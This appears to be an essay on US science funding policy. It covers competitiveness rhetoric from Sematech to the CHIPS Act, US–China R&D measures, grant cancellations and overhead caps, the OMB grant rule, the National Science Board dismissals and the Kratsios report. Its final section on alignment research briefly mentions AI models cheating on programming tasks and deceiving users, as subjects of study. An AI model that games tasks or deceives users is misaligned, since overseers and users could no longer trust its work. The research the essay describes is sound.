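In the 1980s American politicians set out to stop the country's companies from losing to Japanese ones, a broader mission than developing a particular weapon or cure. Japanese firms had taken large parts of the market for cars, televisions and memory chips. In 1983 President Reagan appointed a commission on industrial competitiveness under John Young, the head of Hewlett-Packard. Its 1985 report defined competitiveness as a country's ability to sell its goods in world markets while maintaining or raising its people's real incomes. The condition about incomes matters because a country can also sell more by cutting wages. The commission wanted tax incentives for company research, stronger patent protection and a cabinet department for science and technology, which Congress never created.

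After the Cold War, economic rivalry became the main argument for funding science. In a 1994 book quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, Guston and the psychologist Kenneth Keniston described the claim that science-based innovation was "the essential ingredient of the elixir" for the economy. Japan's success fit this claim poorly, because its companies had overtaken American ones mainly through better manufacturing and had relied on less basic research.

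Sematech, a consortium that fourteen American chip companies formed in 1987, addressed the actual problem more directly. The Defense Department paid about $100 million a year and the companies matched it. The companies had planned to develop manufacturing processes together but were reluctant to show competitors their best methods, so Sematech turned to improving the equipment they all bought from American suppliers. American firms regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s, and Sematech gave up its federal money after 1996.

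It is hard to know how much credit Sematech deserves, because Japan had also signed a trade agreement on chips in 1986, Korean firms were undercutting Japanese memory makers, and Intel dominated the growing market for microprocessors. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared Sematech's members with other American chip companies and estimated that membership led them to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year in total. This suggests that they stopped duplicating one another's work, which is a benefit, but not the increase in American research that a legislator might have wanted from the subsidy.

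### Gathering Storm and the COMPETES Act

By 2005 the worry had moved to China and India. A National Academies committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of the weapons company Lockheed Martin, wrote *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* at the request of members of Congress. The committee asked for federal spending on long-term basic research to rise by 10 per cent a year for seven years, which would nearly double it. It also wanted more science teachers, more scholarships and a new agency for energy research.

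An early version of the National Academies' report *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* stated that China had produced about 600,000 engineers in 2004 and the United States 70,000. Researchers at Duke University found that the Chinese total included diplomas from shorter courses and covered a wider range of subjects. When they counted only bachelor's degrees in comparable subjects, the ratio fell from nearly nine to one to less than three to one. The Academies revised their figures. China still produced more engineers, but it had more than four times as many people.

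Congress responded in 2007 with the America COMPETES Act, which it renewed in 2010. The Act authorised large increases for the NSF, but Congress still had to appropriate the money, and it could appropriate far less than it had authorised. In a 2002 law, for example, Congress authorised $9.8 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2007, but it later appropriated $5.9 billion for that year.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

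The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 repeated the pattern on a larger scale. It authorised $18.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2027, more than twice its 2022 budget. The table gives the NSF's totals in billions of dollars, calculated from yearly figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The final appropriation for fiscal 2026 comes from *NSF Lands $8.75B as Congress Rejects Trump's Proposed 57% Slash* (Cummings, 2026).

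| Law | Fiscal years | Authorised | Regular appropriations | Extra appropriations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America COMPETES Act | 2008–2010 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 2010 renewal | 2011–2013 | 23.5 | 20.7 | 0 |
| CHIPS and Science Act | 2023–2026 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 1.0 |

The extra $3 billion in 2009 was part of the stimulus package after the financial crisis. It brought the NSF's funding slightly above what the first COMPETES Act had authorised, but the reason was a recession rather than foreign competition. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, the NSF has received about 59 per cent of the authorised amount, counting $234 million for construction in fiscal 2025 that President Trump cancelled. Other agencies also fell short. FAS's *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* put the combined gap for the NSF, the Energy Department's Office of Science and NIST at nearly $3 billion in fiscal 2023.

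The chip industry gained much more than research did from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The law appropriated about $52.7 billion for semiconductors, mostly for factories, and added a tax credit. The NSF received $200 million of that money over five years. Legislators who wanted to compete with China could fund factories while only promising money to laboratories. They could defend this choice because a chip shortage had recently stopped production at American car plants.

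### Comparing American and Chinese research

The United States accounted for 69 per cent of the world's research and development spending in 1960 and less than 30 per cent in 2023, according to ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026). In 2024 China spent $1.03 trillion and the United States $1.01 trillion, adjusted for purchasing power. China would not lead without that adjustment.

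China spent about 3.6 trillion yuan that year. At the exchange rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, this was $500 billion, or half the American total. But wages and rents are lower in China, so the same money hires more researchers there than in the United States. Purchasing-power figures allow for this by comparing what the same goods and services cost in each country. On the latest estimate, about 3.5 yuan buy as much in China as a dollar buys in the United States, so 3.6 trillion yuan is equivalent to $1.03 trillion.

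The OECD (2026) warns that these price comparisons cover the whole economy rather than research, and that statisticians may revise them substantially. At four yuan to the dollar, the 2020 rate, China would have spent 90 to 95 per cent as much as the United States. Purchasing-power figures also exaggerate what a laboratory gets when it buys foreign equipment. A microscope that sells for $1 million costs a Chinese laboratory 7.2 million yuan, which the adjustment counts as about $2 million of research.

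Converting China's R&D spending to dollars at market exchange rates understates how much research its salaries buy, and the result shifts with the currency markets. Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026) converts that year's spending of 3.93 trillion yuan to $584.5 billion. At the 2024 exchange rate, it would have been about $546 billion. Xinhua also quotes a government statistician who ranked China second in the world, seven months after the OECD had ranked it first.

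Neither measure shows what kind of research a country pays for. Basic research made up only 7 per cent of China's total in 2025, roughly half the American share, although spending on it grew by 13.3 per cent that year. Most of the rest went to development work in companies. If a country's lead comes from basic research, the totals overstate China's progress.

China is further ahead in the number of papers. It publishes 31 per cent of the world's science and engineering papers and the United States 12 per cent, according to National Science Board figures cited by the AAU, an association of research universities. The board says China passed the United States in 2017. The policy scholar Caroline Wagner gives the year as 2024 in Scroll.in, probably because she used a different database.

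Research quality is harder to compare. ITIF (2026) cites a study by Abhishek Nagaraj and Randol Yao, who found that China produced over 35 per cent of papers in top journals in 2022 and the United States about 25 per cent. Wagner writes that in 2019 China passed the United States in the top 1 per cent of papers by citations. The National Science Board still describes American research as more influential, because an unusually large share of American papers are highly cited.

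Both can be right, because China can publish more of the best papers even if the average American paper is better. Suppose that, of every 1,000 papers in the world, the United States publishes 120 and China 310, and that 1.8 per cent of the American papers and 1.3 per cent of the Chinese ones are among the most cited 1 per cent. The United States would then have about two highly cited papers and China about four. Citations also favour China somewhat, because Chinese researchers are especially likely to cite one another.

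Patent counts are the least informative measure. Chinese applicants filed about 1.8 million patent applications in 2024, according to Ground News' *China surpasses US in research spending*, more than three times as many as Americans. But for years, Chinese local governments paid companies to file, and most applicants never sought protection abroad, which they probably would have done for inventions they expected to sell there.

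### Who gains from a discovery

A result published in Boston can reach Shanghai the same day. If companies everywhere can use it equally well, it makes them all more productive but gives none of them an advantage over the others. The research may still be worth funding. Suppose a discovery costs Americans $1 million and brings the world $10 million in benefits. If Americans receive a quarter of those benefits, roughly their share of the world economy, they gain $2.5 million for the $1 million they spent, though China also benefits and pays nothing.

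To gain an advantage over China from a discovery, American companies must use it sooner or better. If it saves an industry $10 million a month and American companies adopt it eighteen months before their rivals, their lead is worth $180 million, even if the discovery stays useful for fifty years. The value of the lead depends on how quickly each country's companies can adopt the discovery, and which country paid for it may matter little. Vannevar Bush had complained that Americans lived off basic discoveries made in Europe, but the United States became the leading industrial economy while doing so.

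Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in the White House research report of July 2026, *Science A New Golden Age*, that the United States could no longer assume that "the fruits of American science" would go to its own people. The report also recommends industry consortia and gives the example of EUV LLC, through which Intel and other companies paid American national laboratories, starting in 1997, to develop a way of printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light.

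EUV LLC is an odd example for a report about keeping the benefits of research at home. The research succeeded, but only ASML, a Dutch company, now sells the machines, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea used them in mass production years before Intel did. The United States kept some of the benefits, because ASML makes the light sources at a company it bought in San Diego, and its reliance on American parts helped Washington press the Dutch government to block sales to China.

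### What stays local

Defenders of the competitiveness argument reply that a published paper contains only part of what people need to know. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None built a working laser from published articles alone, and those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one. Much of what they needed was tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by working alongside someone and can't easily write down.

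Patents offer evidence on a larger scale. Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson (1993) compared later patents that cited a given American patent with similar patents from the same period that did not. The citing patents were much more likely to come from the same country and metropolitan area as the cited patent, though this effect slowly faded with time. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean (2005) repeated the comparison with more closely matched technologies. The effect within the United States mostly disappeared, but the national effect, which the competitiveness argument depends on, remained.

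There is probably a real home advantage, but it is temporary and belongs largely to people, who can move. According to NCSES's *Executive Summary*, 46 per cent of American science and engineering workers with doctorates in 2023 were born abroad. If a Chinese student stays after finishing a doctorate in California, the United States gains skills that China helped pay for, but if she goes home, she takes her tacit knowledge with her. Kellogg Insight's *Can America Win the New Race for Scientific Leadership* therefore calls it self-defeating to close the country off while competitors recruit the same people.

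A country can also retain skilled scientists and engineers without training many of its own citizens. The mathematician Shirley McBay, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, noted that in 2001 American universities awarded 5,028 doctorates in the physical sciences and engineering to foreigners and 401 to members of underrepresented minorities. She thought many members of those minorities saw this disparity as a lack of commitment to their education.

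### Security reviews and the China Initiative

A government that funds research to beat its rivals has a reason to control who takes part if those rivals can use American results. In 1985, a Reagan administration directive left fundamental research open unless the government classified it. This rule disrupted little cooperation because few Soviet scientists worked in American laboratories.

China is a different kind of rival from Japan because for years it was also American researchers' most frequent foreign partner, and both governments encouraged the collaboration. A speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Rekindling the U.S. China S&T Relationship* (2024) recalled that an official dialogue on innovation began in 2007, turned into a forum for American trade demands, and ended in 2017. When the two countries renewed their general science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research.

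In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against the theft of trade secrets and technology. Prosecutors also charged professors with hiding Chinese jobs or grants. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a year after his arrest. *MIT Technology Review* found that nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the initiative in February 2022.

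The government had a legitimate interest in disclosure, because a researcher who is secretly paid twice for the same work is cheating a funder, and reviewers need to know about conflicts of interest. But a university can deal with most such cases by correcting a form or refusing a grant, and the threat of prison affected many people who had hidden nothing. Although the policy was meant to keep knowledge in the United States, it gave some of the scientists who had that knowledge a reason to leave. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country and 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. An advocacy group helped to recruit the respondents, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer.

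Research security has since become routine. The CHIPS and Science Act bars members of certain foreign talent programmes from federal research awards and led the NSF to set up a research security office. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed to cut that office by 26 per cent, the engineering directorate by 75 per cent and the office for international cooperation by 80 per cent.

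### Money for listed technologies

Competition also gives officials a reason to choose which fields of research to support. The CHIPS and Science Act lists key technologies, including artificial intelligence, quantum information science, biotechnology and advanced energy, and requires the NSF's director to update the list every year. It also authorised $3.35 billion for fiscal 2024 for a new NSF directorate that helps turn research into products, but the directorate received $618 million. The shortage of money therefore limited this change more than scientists' objections did.

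The list mattered more when the administration wanted to shrink the budget. Its 2026 request would have cut the NSF by 57 per cent but slightly increased spending on artificial intelligence and quantum science. Their combined share of the agency's budget would have risen from just under 10 per cent to about 23 per cent, assuming no project is counted under both headings. Mathematics and the physical sciences would have lost two thirds of their money. Quantum mechanics itself would not have qualified for such a list in 1925. Congress rejected the 57 per cent cut.

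### China and the Soviet Union as reasons to spend

The Soviet threat brought more money to science, but a 1998 congressional review, quoted in AEI's *The New Republic of Science*, went too far in saying that the Cold War had made science "politically unassailable", since the period included the Mansfield Amendment. In 2023 prices, the NSF's appropriation rose from about $420 million in fiscal 1958 to $3.5 billion in fiscal 1966. It then fell by a quarter in three years, even though the Soviet threat had not diminished.

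The NSF's budget grew more slowly during the rivalry with Japan. Reagan proposed in 1987 to double it in five years, but doubling took eight years, and longer after adjusting for inflation. The budget has barely grown in real terms during the rivalry with China. The appropriation for fiscal 2025 was only 2 per cent higher in real terms than that for fiscal 2003, despite laws that promised to double it.

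Part of the reason is that the government was the only customer for missiles in the arms race. In an economic race the competitors are companies, which already pay for most American research. A legislator worried about China can favor a tariff, a tax credit or a chip factory instead of research funding. Christopher Hill, a policy scholar, argued in 2006 that the United States had become an expensive place to do science and predicted that research would lose its special standing as a source of growth.

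Melissa Flagg (2026), a former Pentagon research official, questions the goal of leading in every field in *Getting the Questions Right Is Very, Very Important*. She argues that it was a strategy for a time when Washington paid for a very large share of the world's research and American factories could use the results. She wants policymakers to be honest about whether the country can still do this, and about who benefits. In 2026, hackers linked to Iran broke into at least 55 municipal water systems in nine states through known weaknesses in cheap equipment. Taxpayers in those towns had funded research for eighty years on the promise of security, but the hackers did not need superior technology to break in.

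The water systems suggest that new knowledge does not protect people who cannot afford to use existing knowledge. They are weak evidence against research leadership, since a country could both fund physics and replace its pumps' control systems.

Her doubt about leading in every field is harder to answer. In 1960 the United States spent more on research than all other countries combined, so it could have outspent them in every field by dividing its money in the same proportions as they did. The United States and China now each account for about 27 per cent of the world total. If China puts twice its usual share into batteries, the United States can match it only by taking money from other fields or raising its total research budget. The National Academy's 1993 goal of being among the leaders in every major field may still be affordable. Trump asked Kratsios how to make the country the "unrivaled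 world leader" in critical and emerging technologies, and two months later his administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half.

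## The government takes more control of grants, 2013 to 2026

Bauman and Proxmire had targeted individual grants, but in March 2013 Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, targeted a whole discipline. His amendment to a spending bill barred the NSF from funding political science unless its director certified that a project promoted national security or the country's economic interests. The field received about $10 million a year of the NSF's roughly $7 billion budget, so there was little money to save. The NSF cancelled its next round of political science grants, and the restriction lapsed in January 2014.

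In April 2013 Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, drafted a bill that would have required the NSF director to certify that each project the agency funded was groundbreaking, served the national interest and did not duplicate other federal research. A milder bill, which required a written explanation of how each grant served the national interest, passed the House by 236 votes to 178 in February 2016, but the Senate never voted on it. A compromise law passed in January 2017 kept peer review and the NSF's existing criteria.

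Nobody can certify in advance that a project will be groundbreaking, but a plain explanation of why it deserves public money is a modest request. The NSF had itself started asking for one before the House voted.

Coburn and Smith worked through legislation, which other members of Congress could vote down. Since January 2025, most of the pressure has come from the executive branch, which has issued orders and cancelled grants without needing a vote in Congress.

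### Cancelled grants

In early 2025, NIH and the NSF began cancelling grants that officials said no longer fitted agency priorities. Many concerned diversity, gender identity or misinformation. NIH cancelled more than 2,000 grants, and The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) puts the NSF's total above 1,700. According to Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos*, political staff at NIH circulated lists of forbidden words, and some researchers offered to reword their applications before anyone objected.

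The government also cut off funding to whole universities, accusing them of tolerating antisemitism. It cancelled $400 million in grants and contracts at Columbia in March 2025 and froze $2.2 billion at Harvard in April. Columbia agreed in July to pay $221 million, and most of its grants resumed. Harvard sued, and in September a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the university's right to free speech. The government appealed.

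Researchers and states also sued over the NIH cancellations, and a federal judge found them unlawful in June 2025. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let NIH withhold the $783 million at stake, reasoning that claims for grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes. A different majority of five left in place the ruling against the guidance that led to the cancellations. A scientist could therefore win a ruling against the policy and still have to sue in another court for the money.

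Scientific American estimated in mid-2026 that about 2,600 grants worth $1.4 billion were still unresolved. Braun and Guston had warned that a funder can also break a bargain, by failing to provide what it agreed to. The uncertainty harms even researchers who have not yet lost funding, because a laboratory that cannot rely on the last three years of a five-year grant will hesitate to hire anyone for five years.

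### The 15 per cent limit on overhead

On 7 February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay no more than 15 per cent of direct costs for overhead, starting three days later. Under the cap, a university with a negotiated rate of 60 per cent would have received $15 instead of $60 on every $100 of eligible direct costs. The 1991 cap, which followed the Stanford affair, had covered only administration, but this one covered buildings too. NIH said that $9 billion of the $35 billion it spent on grants in 2023 had gone to overhead, and that the cap would save more than $4 billion a year.

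Since 2018, Congress's spending laws had barred NIH from changing how it paid indirect costs. A federal judge blocked the agency's limit on these payments before it took effect and made the order permanent in April 2025. An appeals court upheld the ruling in January 2026. Judges also blocked similar limits at the Energy Department, the NSF and the Defense Department.

The government's best argument is that universities often accept overhead rates of 10 to 15 per cent from private foundations. Universities reply that foundations let them charge some costs directly that the government counts as overhead. Universities can also afford a few grants with low overhead rates when another funder has already paid for the building, but they could not run the building if every funder paid that little.

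Ten associations of universities, hospitals and research institutes proposed an alternative in 2025, with help from Kelvin Droegemeier, a science adviser in Trump's first term. Their Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model would replace the single negotiated rate with costs tied to each project, such as its laboratory space and safety reviews, plus a charge for general administration. Taxpayers could see what they were paying for, but the model would require extra accounting. Agencies were still using negotiated rates in July 2026.

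### Political approval of grants

In May 2025 Trump signed an order on "gold standard science", which remains in force. It lists nine qualities that federal research should have, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review, and few scientists would object to them. Critics objected to the order's enforcement, because it made political appointees responsible for correcting alleged violations, and an appointee could cite ordinary uncertainty to discard an unwelcome finding.

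A second order, in August 2025, directed agencies to have senior appointees review grants and to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advice. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed making this a binding rule. Competitive awards, which average about $200 billion a year, would need an appointee's approval. Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026) quotes a requirement that these awards "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". The rule would also make it easier for agencies to cancel projects already under way.

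The proposed rule would forbid spending on initiatives that "promote anti-American values", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *OMB issues proposed rule updating requirements for federal financial assistance* (2026). That phrase is at least as vague as the catch-all category of misconduct that the government dropped in 2000.

OMB says the changes would prevent waste and make recipients accountable. *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (Roll Call, 2026) quotes Jonathan Butcher of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who said peer review was "deeply in need of reform" and should fit the administration's priorities. Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, objected that the rule would conflict with Congress's control of spending. OMB received 496,769 comments. An analysis of 51,000 of them found 94 per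 cent opposed, but advocacy groups had organised many of the comments, so the figure reflects their campaigning more than public opinion.

In September Congress barred OMB from finishing the rule before 11 December 2026, and Collins supports extending the block. The NSF has dropped the parts of its new grant policy that relied on the proposal. Other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their policies, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' association.

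### The compact offered to universities

In October 2025 the administration sent nine universities a "Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education". Those that signed could expect preference for federal money. In exchange they would freeze tuition for five years, limit foreign students to 15 per cent of undergraduates, ignore race and sex in admissions, and change or abolish units that belittled conservative ideas.

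After decades of argument about an unwritten contract, this one was in writing, and it had almost nothing to do with research. MIT was the first university to refuse to sign, and its president, Sally Kornbluth, wrote that science funding should depend on "scientific merit alone". Six other universities refused, and Vanderbilt and the University of Texas had not signed by the end of the year.

Giving preference to signatories would have sent some money to weaker research, because the quality of a physicist's proposal doesn't depend on what her university charges undergraduates. Some of the demands were still reasonable subjects for legislation, and voters may well want cheaper tuition.

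### Budgets proposed and budgets passed

The administration's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut the NSF by 57 per cent and NIH by about 40 per cent. Congress instead cut the NSF by about 3 per cent and gave NIH a small increase. According to Physics World's *Critics deride US administration’s ‘golden age of science’ report*, the administration again proposed to cut the NSF by more than half for fiscal 2027, and to cut NASA by 23 per cent and the Energy Department's Office of Science by 15 per cent. Congress has not passed final budgets for that year, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

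Congress's resistance protected total funding better than the number of grants. Scientific American reported that NIH and the NSF were making about three quarters of their usual number of awards. One cause is that OMB told NIH in 2025 to pay for many grants in full at the start. With $10 million for new projects, an agency can begin 20 five-year grants at $500,000 a year. If it must set aside the full $2.5 million for each, the same $10 million still goes to science but covers only four grants, and the other 16 laboratories have to wait.

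A proposed cut can also affect projects before Congress votes on it. Managers at a NASA centre began moving engineers to projects that the 2026 budget request would have spared, and a team designing an X-ray space telescope lost its systems engineers. Staff departures and a government shutdown delayed the work further. The team's first cost estimate was 10 per cent too high, and it ran out of time to fix the problem. NASA then turned down the telescope. The design may have been too expensive even without these disruptions.

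### The Science Board and who should be in charge

On 24 April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board by email and gave no reason. Congress had created the board in 1950 to set the NSF's policy, within priorities chosen by the president and Congress, and to approve its largest programmes.

Four days later, the White House justified the firings by citing *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 case about patent judges whom the Senate had not confirmed, Harvey (2026) reports in *White House cites Supreme Court case to justify science purge*. The Supreme Court held that such officials could not make final decisions that no confirmed official could reverse. A 2012 law ended Senate confirmation for board members, so the case raised a real question about their authority. But the Court had let the patent judges stay and given a confirmed official power over their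 decisions. Jefferson Powell, a constitutional scholar at Duke, told The California Tech that firing the members leaves the problem "unaddressed", since any replacements would also lack Senate confirmation.

The argument that followed was about democracy as much as law. Gennady Samorodnitsky, a Cornell professor, said the government ultimately decides because it provides the money. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, said every president expects advisers to follow executive and legislative priorities. Roger Beachy, one of the dismissed members, asked whether the White House or scientists would now direct the agency.

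Beachy's question leaves out Congress, which voters also elect. Under the law Congress passed, board members serve six-year terms and a third of the seats come open every two years, so a president can fill 16 of the 24 seats in one term without firing anyone. The board is still under democratic control, but its terms are staggered so that one election can't change everything at once.

Accountability is democratic when elected people set a rule in public, officials apply it to friends and opponents alike, and outsiders can check what they do. It becomes partisan control when officials use power over particular people or grants to reward allies, punish critics or decide a finding in advance. Coburn's amendment was poor policy, but it passes most of this test, while the dismissals do worse. According to the board's former chair, Victor McCrary, the budget office had already told NSF leaders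 not to show the board their spending plans, although the board had a legal duty to oversee them.

Trump had appointed about a third of the members himself, to terms that were due to end within weeks, so the dismissals were not simply a purge of Democrats. The stronger objection is that the president set aside an arrangement Congress had made by law. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on Babin's committee, said he should have asked Congress to fix any legal problem.

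The administration's choice of research topics is harder to judge. Quinn (2026) reports that the administration is paying for studies of vaccine injuries, 5G harms, and alleged links between gender dysphoria and violence. An elected government is entitled to ask questions that most scientists consider settled. Whether the studies are partisan depends on who judged the proposals and whether the agencies will publish results they dislike.

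The NSF has had no confirmed director since April 2025. On 18 November 2026 the Senate health committee dropped a vote on the nomination of Jim O'Neill, an investor and former health official. Its Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, thought O'Neill "did not do enough to stand up for science", as quoted in SEJ's *Senate Panel Vote On National Science Foundation Nominee Is Abruptly Pulled* (2026).

### Science: A New Golden Age

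On 21 July 2026 the White House published *Science: A New Golden Age*, Michael Kratsios's attempt to replace Bush's report. He argues that spending has grown while discovery has slowed, and blames the way agencies award money. Researchers spend nearly half their federally funded time on paperwork. The average age of new NIH investigators rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2008. He writes that review panels back the least divisive proposals, and that officials face questions from Congress when they fund a failure but no penalty when they reject a breakthrough.

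Much of this is fair, but some of the evidence is out of date. Kratsios writes that drug approvals have flatlined since the 1990s, but American regulators approved about 23 new drugs a year from 2001 to 2010 and about 47 a year from 2016 to 2025. He also reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars has fallen eighty-fold since 1950, halving every nine years. At that pace a fall that large takes 57 years, so the figure covers the decline only up to about 2007 and leaves out the recovery.

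Kratsios also rejects the linear model. He thinks it suited 1945, but that basic research and engineering now continually advance each other, as Stokes argued. He describes the "implicit bargain" of the postwar order as an assumption that technological strength would follow if government funded basic research and kept markets open. His main evidence is that Asian companies came to manufacture flat-panel displays and important batteries that Americans had invented. These cases support his call for help with manufacturing, but they don't show that the agencies chose the wrong research, since the inventions worked.

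### Who would choose under the new mechanisms

Kratsios wants agencies to use several ways of awarding money alongside the ordinary panel, and each gives the choice to somebody different.

| Mechanism | How it works | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Golden ticket | One reviewer can rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject | A single scientist |
| Fast grant | A short application gets an answer within days | A programme manager or a few experts |
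| X-Lab | The NSF pays an independent, full-time team as it reaches milestones | Managers choose the team, which chooses its methods |
| Long fellowship | A researcher gets several years of money with little reporting | Reviewers choose the person, who chooses the projects |
| Metascience unit | Staff run experiments on ways of awarding grants | The agency's director, who decides what to keep |

Golden tickets need rationing, because ten reviewers with one each could decide every award on a panel that can fund only ten proposals. The best evidence for long fellowships is still the study of Hughes investigators. The case for fast grants rests on a private programme that answered applicants in 48 hours. It began as an emergency fund for Covid research, where the important questions were unusually obvious.

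Metascience units are the most promising idea on the list, because only a large agency can run some of the experiments. If 1 per cent of ordinary grants lead to a breakthrough and golden tickets would raise that to 2 per cent, a trial would need about 2,300 grants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A small foundation could not run a trial that large, but NIH could, because it normally makes about 10,000 new research awards a year.

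None of these mechanisms requires a political appointee to approve a grant, but some would make it easier for an appointee to influence the decision. A programme manager, who reports to a superior at the agency, is easier to pressure than a panel of outside scientists. Golden tickets and fellowships keep the choice with scientists, so they would be safer under any administration that wanted particular results. OMB's rule would give an appointee authority over all of these mechanisms, so an appointee could refuse a grant even after a reviewer had used a golden ticket on it.

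### The case for the report and the case against

Supporters have a good argument that the government has relied too heavily on one kind of grant to one kind of institution, without testing that approach. In *City Journal*, a director at a think tank whose board once included Kratsios argues that more money for the existing institutions would buy more of the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* (2026) also welcomed the report as constructive but warned that metascience units need secure money and authority.

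Its main criticism was that OMB's rule conflicts with the gold standard policy, which demands openness, because the rule would stop grants from paying publication costs without special approval. In *OSTP Vision for Science is a ‘Golden Age’ for Corporations* (2026), Cole Donovan, a former White House science official who now works for an advocacy group, goes further. He notes that Kratsios praises "permissionless innovation" while the administration makes scientists seek permission from appointees. He thinks the report's purpose is to justify moving money from universities to favoured companies. Its proposals could serve that purpose, but long fellowships and portable student grants would be an odd way to do it, because they would mostly go to people at universities.

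The proposed cuts are a more serious problem. Kratsios himself writes that when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten, noise in the reviews begins to drown out the signal. The NSF usually funds about a quarter of proposals. If Congress halved its budget and nothing else changed, it would fund about one in eight, and its choices would become more arbitrary for the reason he gives. City Journal acknowledges the cuts and cites a Congressional Budget Office finding that civilian research spending can reduce the deficit over thirty years, which is a good reason not to cut it.

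At a House hearing the day after publication, Kratsios disclaimed responsibility for OMB's rule, according to Donovan. His office is separate from OMB, but OMB director Russell Vought co-signed the budget memorandum attached to the report. The memorandum gave the largest research agencies 90 days to plan how they would carry out its priorities (Cobb 2026).

### Bush's terms and Kratsios's

| | Bush, 1945 | Kratsios, 2026 |
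|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Scientists choose their subjects | Elected officials set priorities, and scientists design the research |
| Who performs | Universities and research institutes | These, plus X-Labs, start-ups, companies and national laboratories |
| What scientists promise | Health, jobs and security, from some unknown fraction of projects | The same, with Americans benefiting first, and leadership in chosen technologies |
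| Who checks | The foundation, answering to the president and Congress | Agency officials, metascience units and people who repeat experiments |

The largest change is in the first row. Kratsios writes that only bodies "directly responsive to the political process" can set priorities, and that the independent role of scientists is to design and carry out the work. Bush's wartime contracts gave researchers that much freedom, but he thought they needed more in peacetime. Kratsios also hopes that in ten years researchers will feel free to pursue "vital questions" they cannot pursue now. His long fellowships would give them that freedom. But according to Donovan, scientists at the Energy Department already have to justify every project as part of the Genesis Mission.

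The report's most definite promise is that Genesis will double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. There are no agreed measures of either, so the metascience units would have to choose some before they could tell whether the programme had worked. The units would report to agency directors whom the president can dismiss, and Eos quotes Kratsios calling Genesis "the crown jewel of American AI for science". A unit would therefore need unusual protection to publish a finding that the programme had fallen short.

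## Who pays for alignment research, and on what terms

Kratsios wants scientists to use AI to make discoveries faster. Alignment research, a much smaller field, studies the AI systems themselves. It tries to make them pursue what people intend and to find out whether they do. For example, a researcher might train a model to admit when it has cheated on a programming task, or examine its internal calculations for signs that it is deceiving its users.

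The results of alignment research are partly a public good. Once someone publishes a way of detecting deception by AI models, any developer can use it without leaving less for others, and if it prevents an accident, it protects people who never bought anything from the developer. But companies also gain from this research. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. A company therefore has a stronger reason to pay for research that makes its own models more useful than for research that mainly benefits strangers and rivals. The terms of publication matter as much as the amount of funding, because the public gains much less from a method that its owner keeps secret.

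### AI companies

AI companies are probably the largest funders, through the salaries and computing power they provide to their safety teams, but they do not publish comparable accounts of this spending. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise in July 2023, offering a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team the following May. A company can usually reassign its researchers whenever it likes, while a university that loses a federal grant can challenge the decision in court.

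Researchers inside a company can study unreleased models and the data used to train them. In exchange, the company sets their priorities, owns their results and decides what they may publish.

Companies have also begun to pay outsiders to check their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, far more than any government programme for alignment research. But this is an expected investment rather than a grant, and it also covers work such as testing safeguards against misuse.

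*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has yearly revenue of about $70 billion, so it could afford to lose Anthropic as a client. But it also sells services that use Anthropic's models, and a damaging evaluation could hurt that business.

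### Donors

In February 2025, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. It listed 21 research areas and let applicants propose projects within them.

Donors also pay for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

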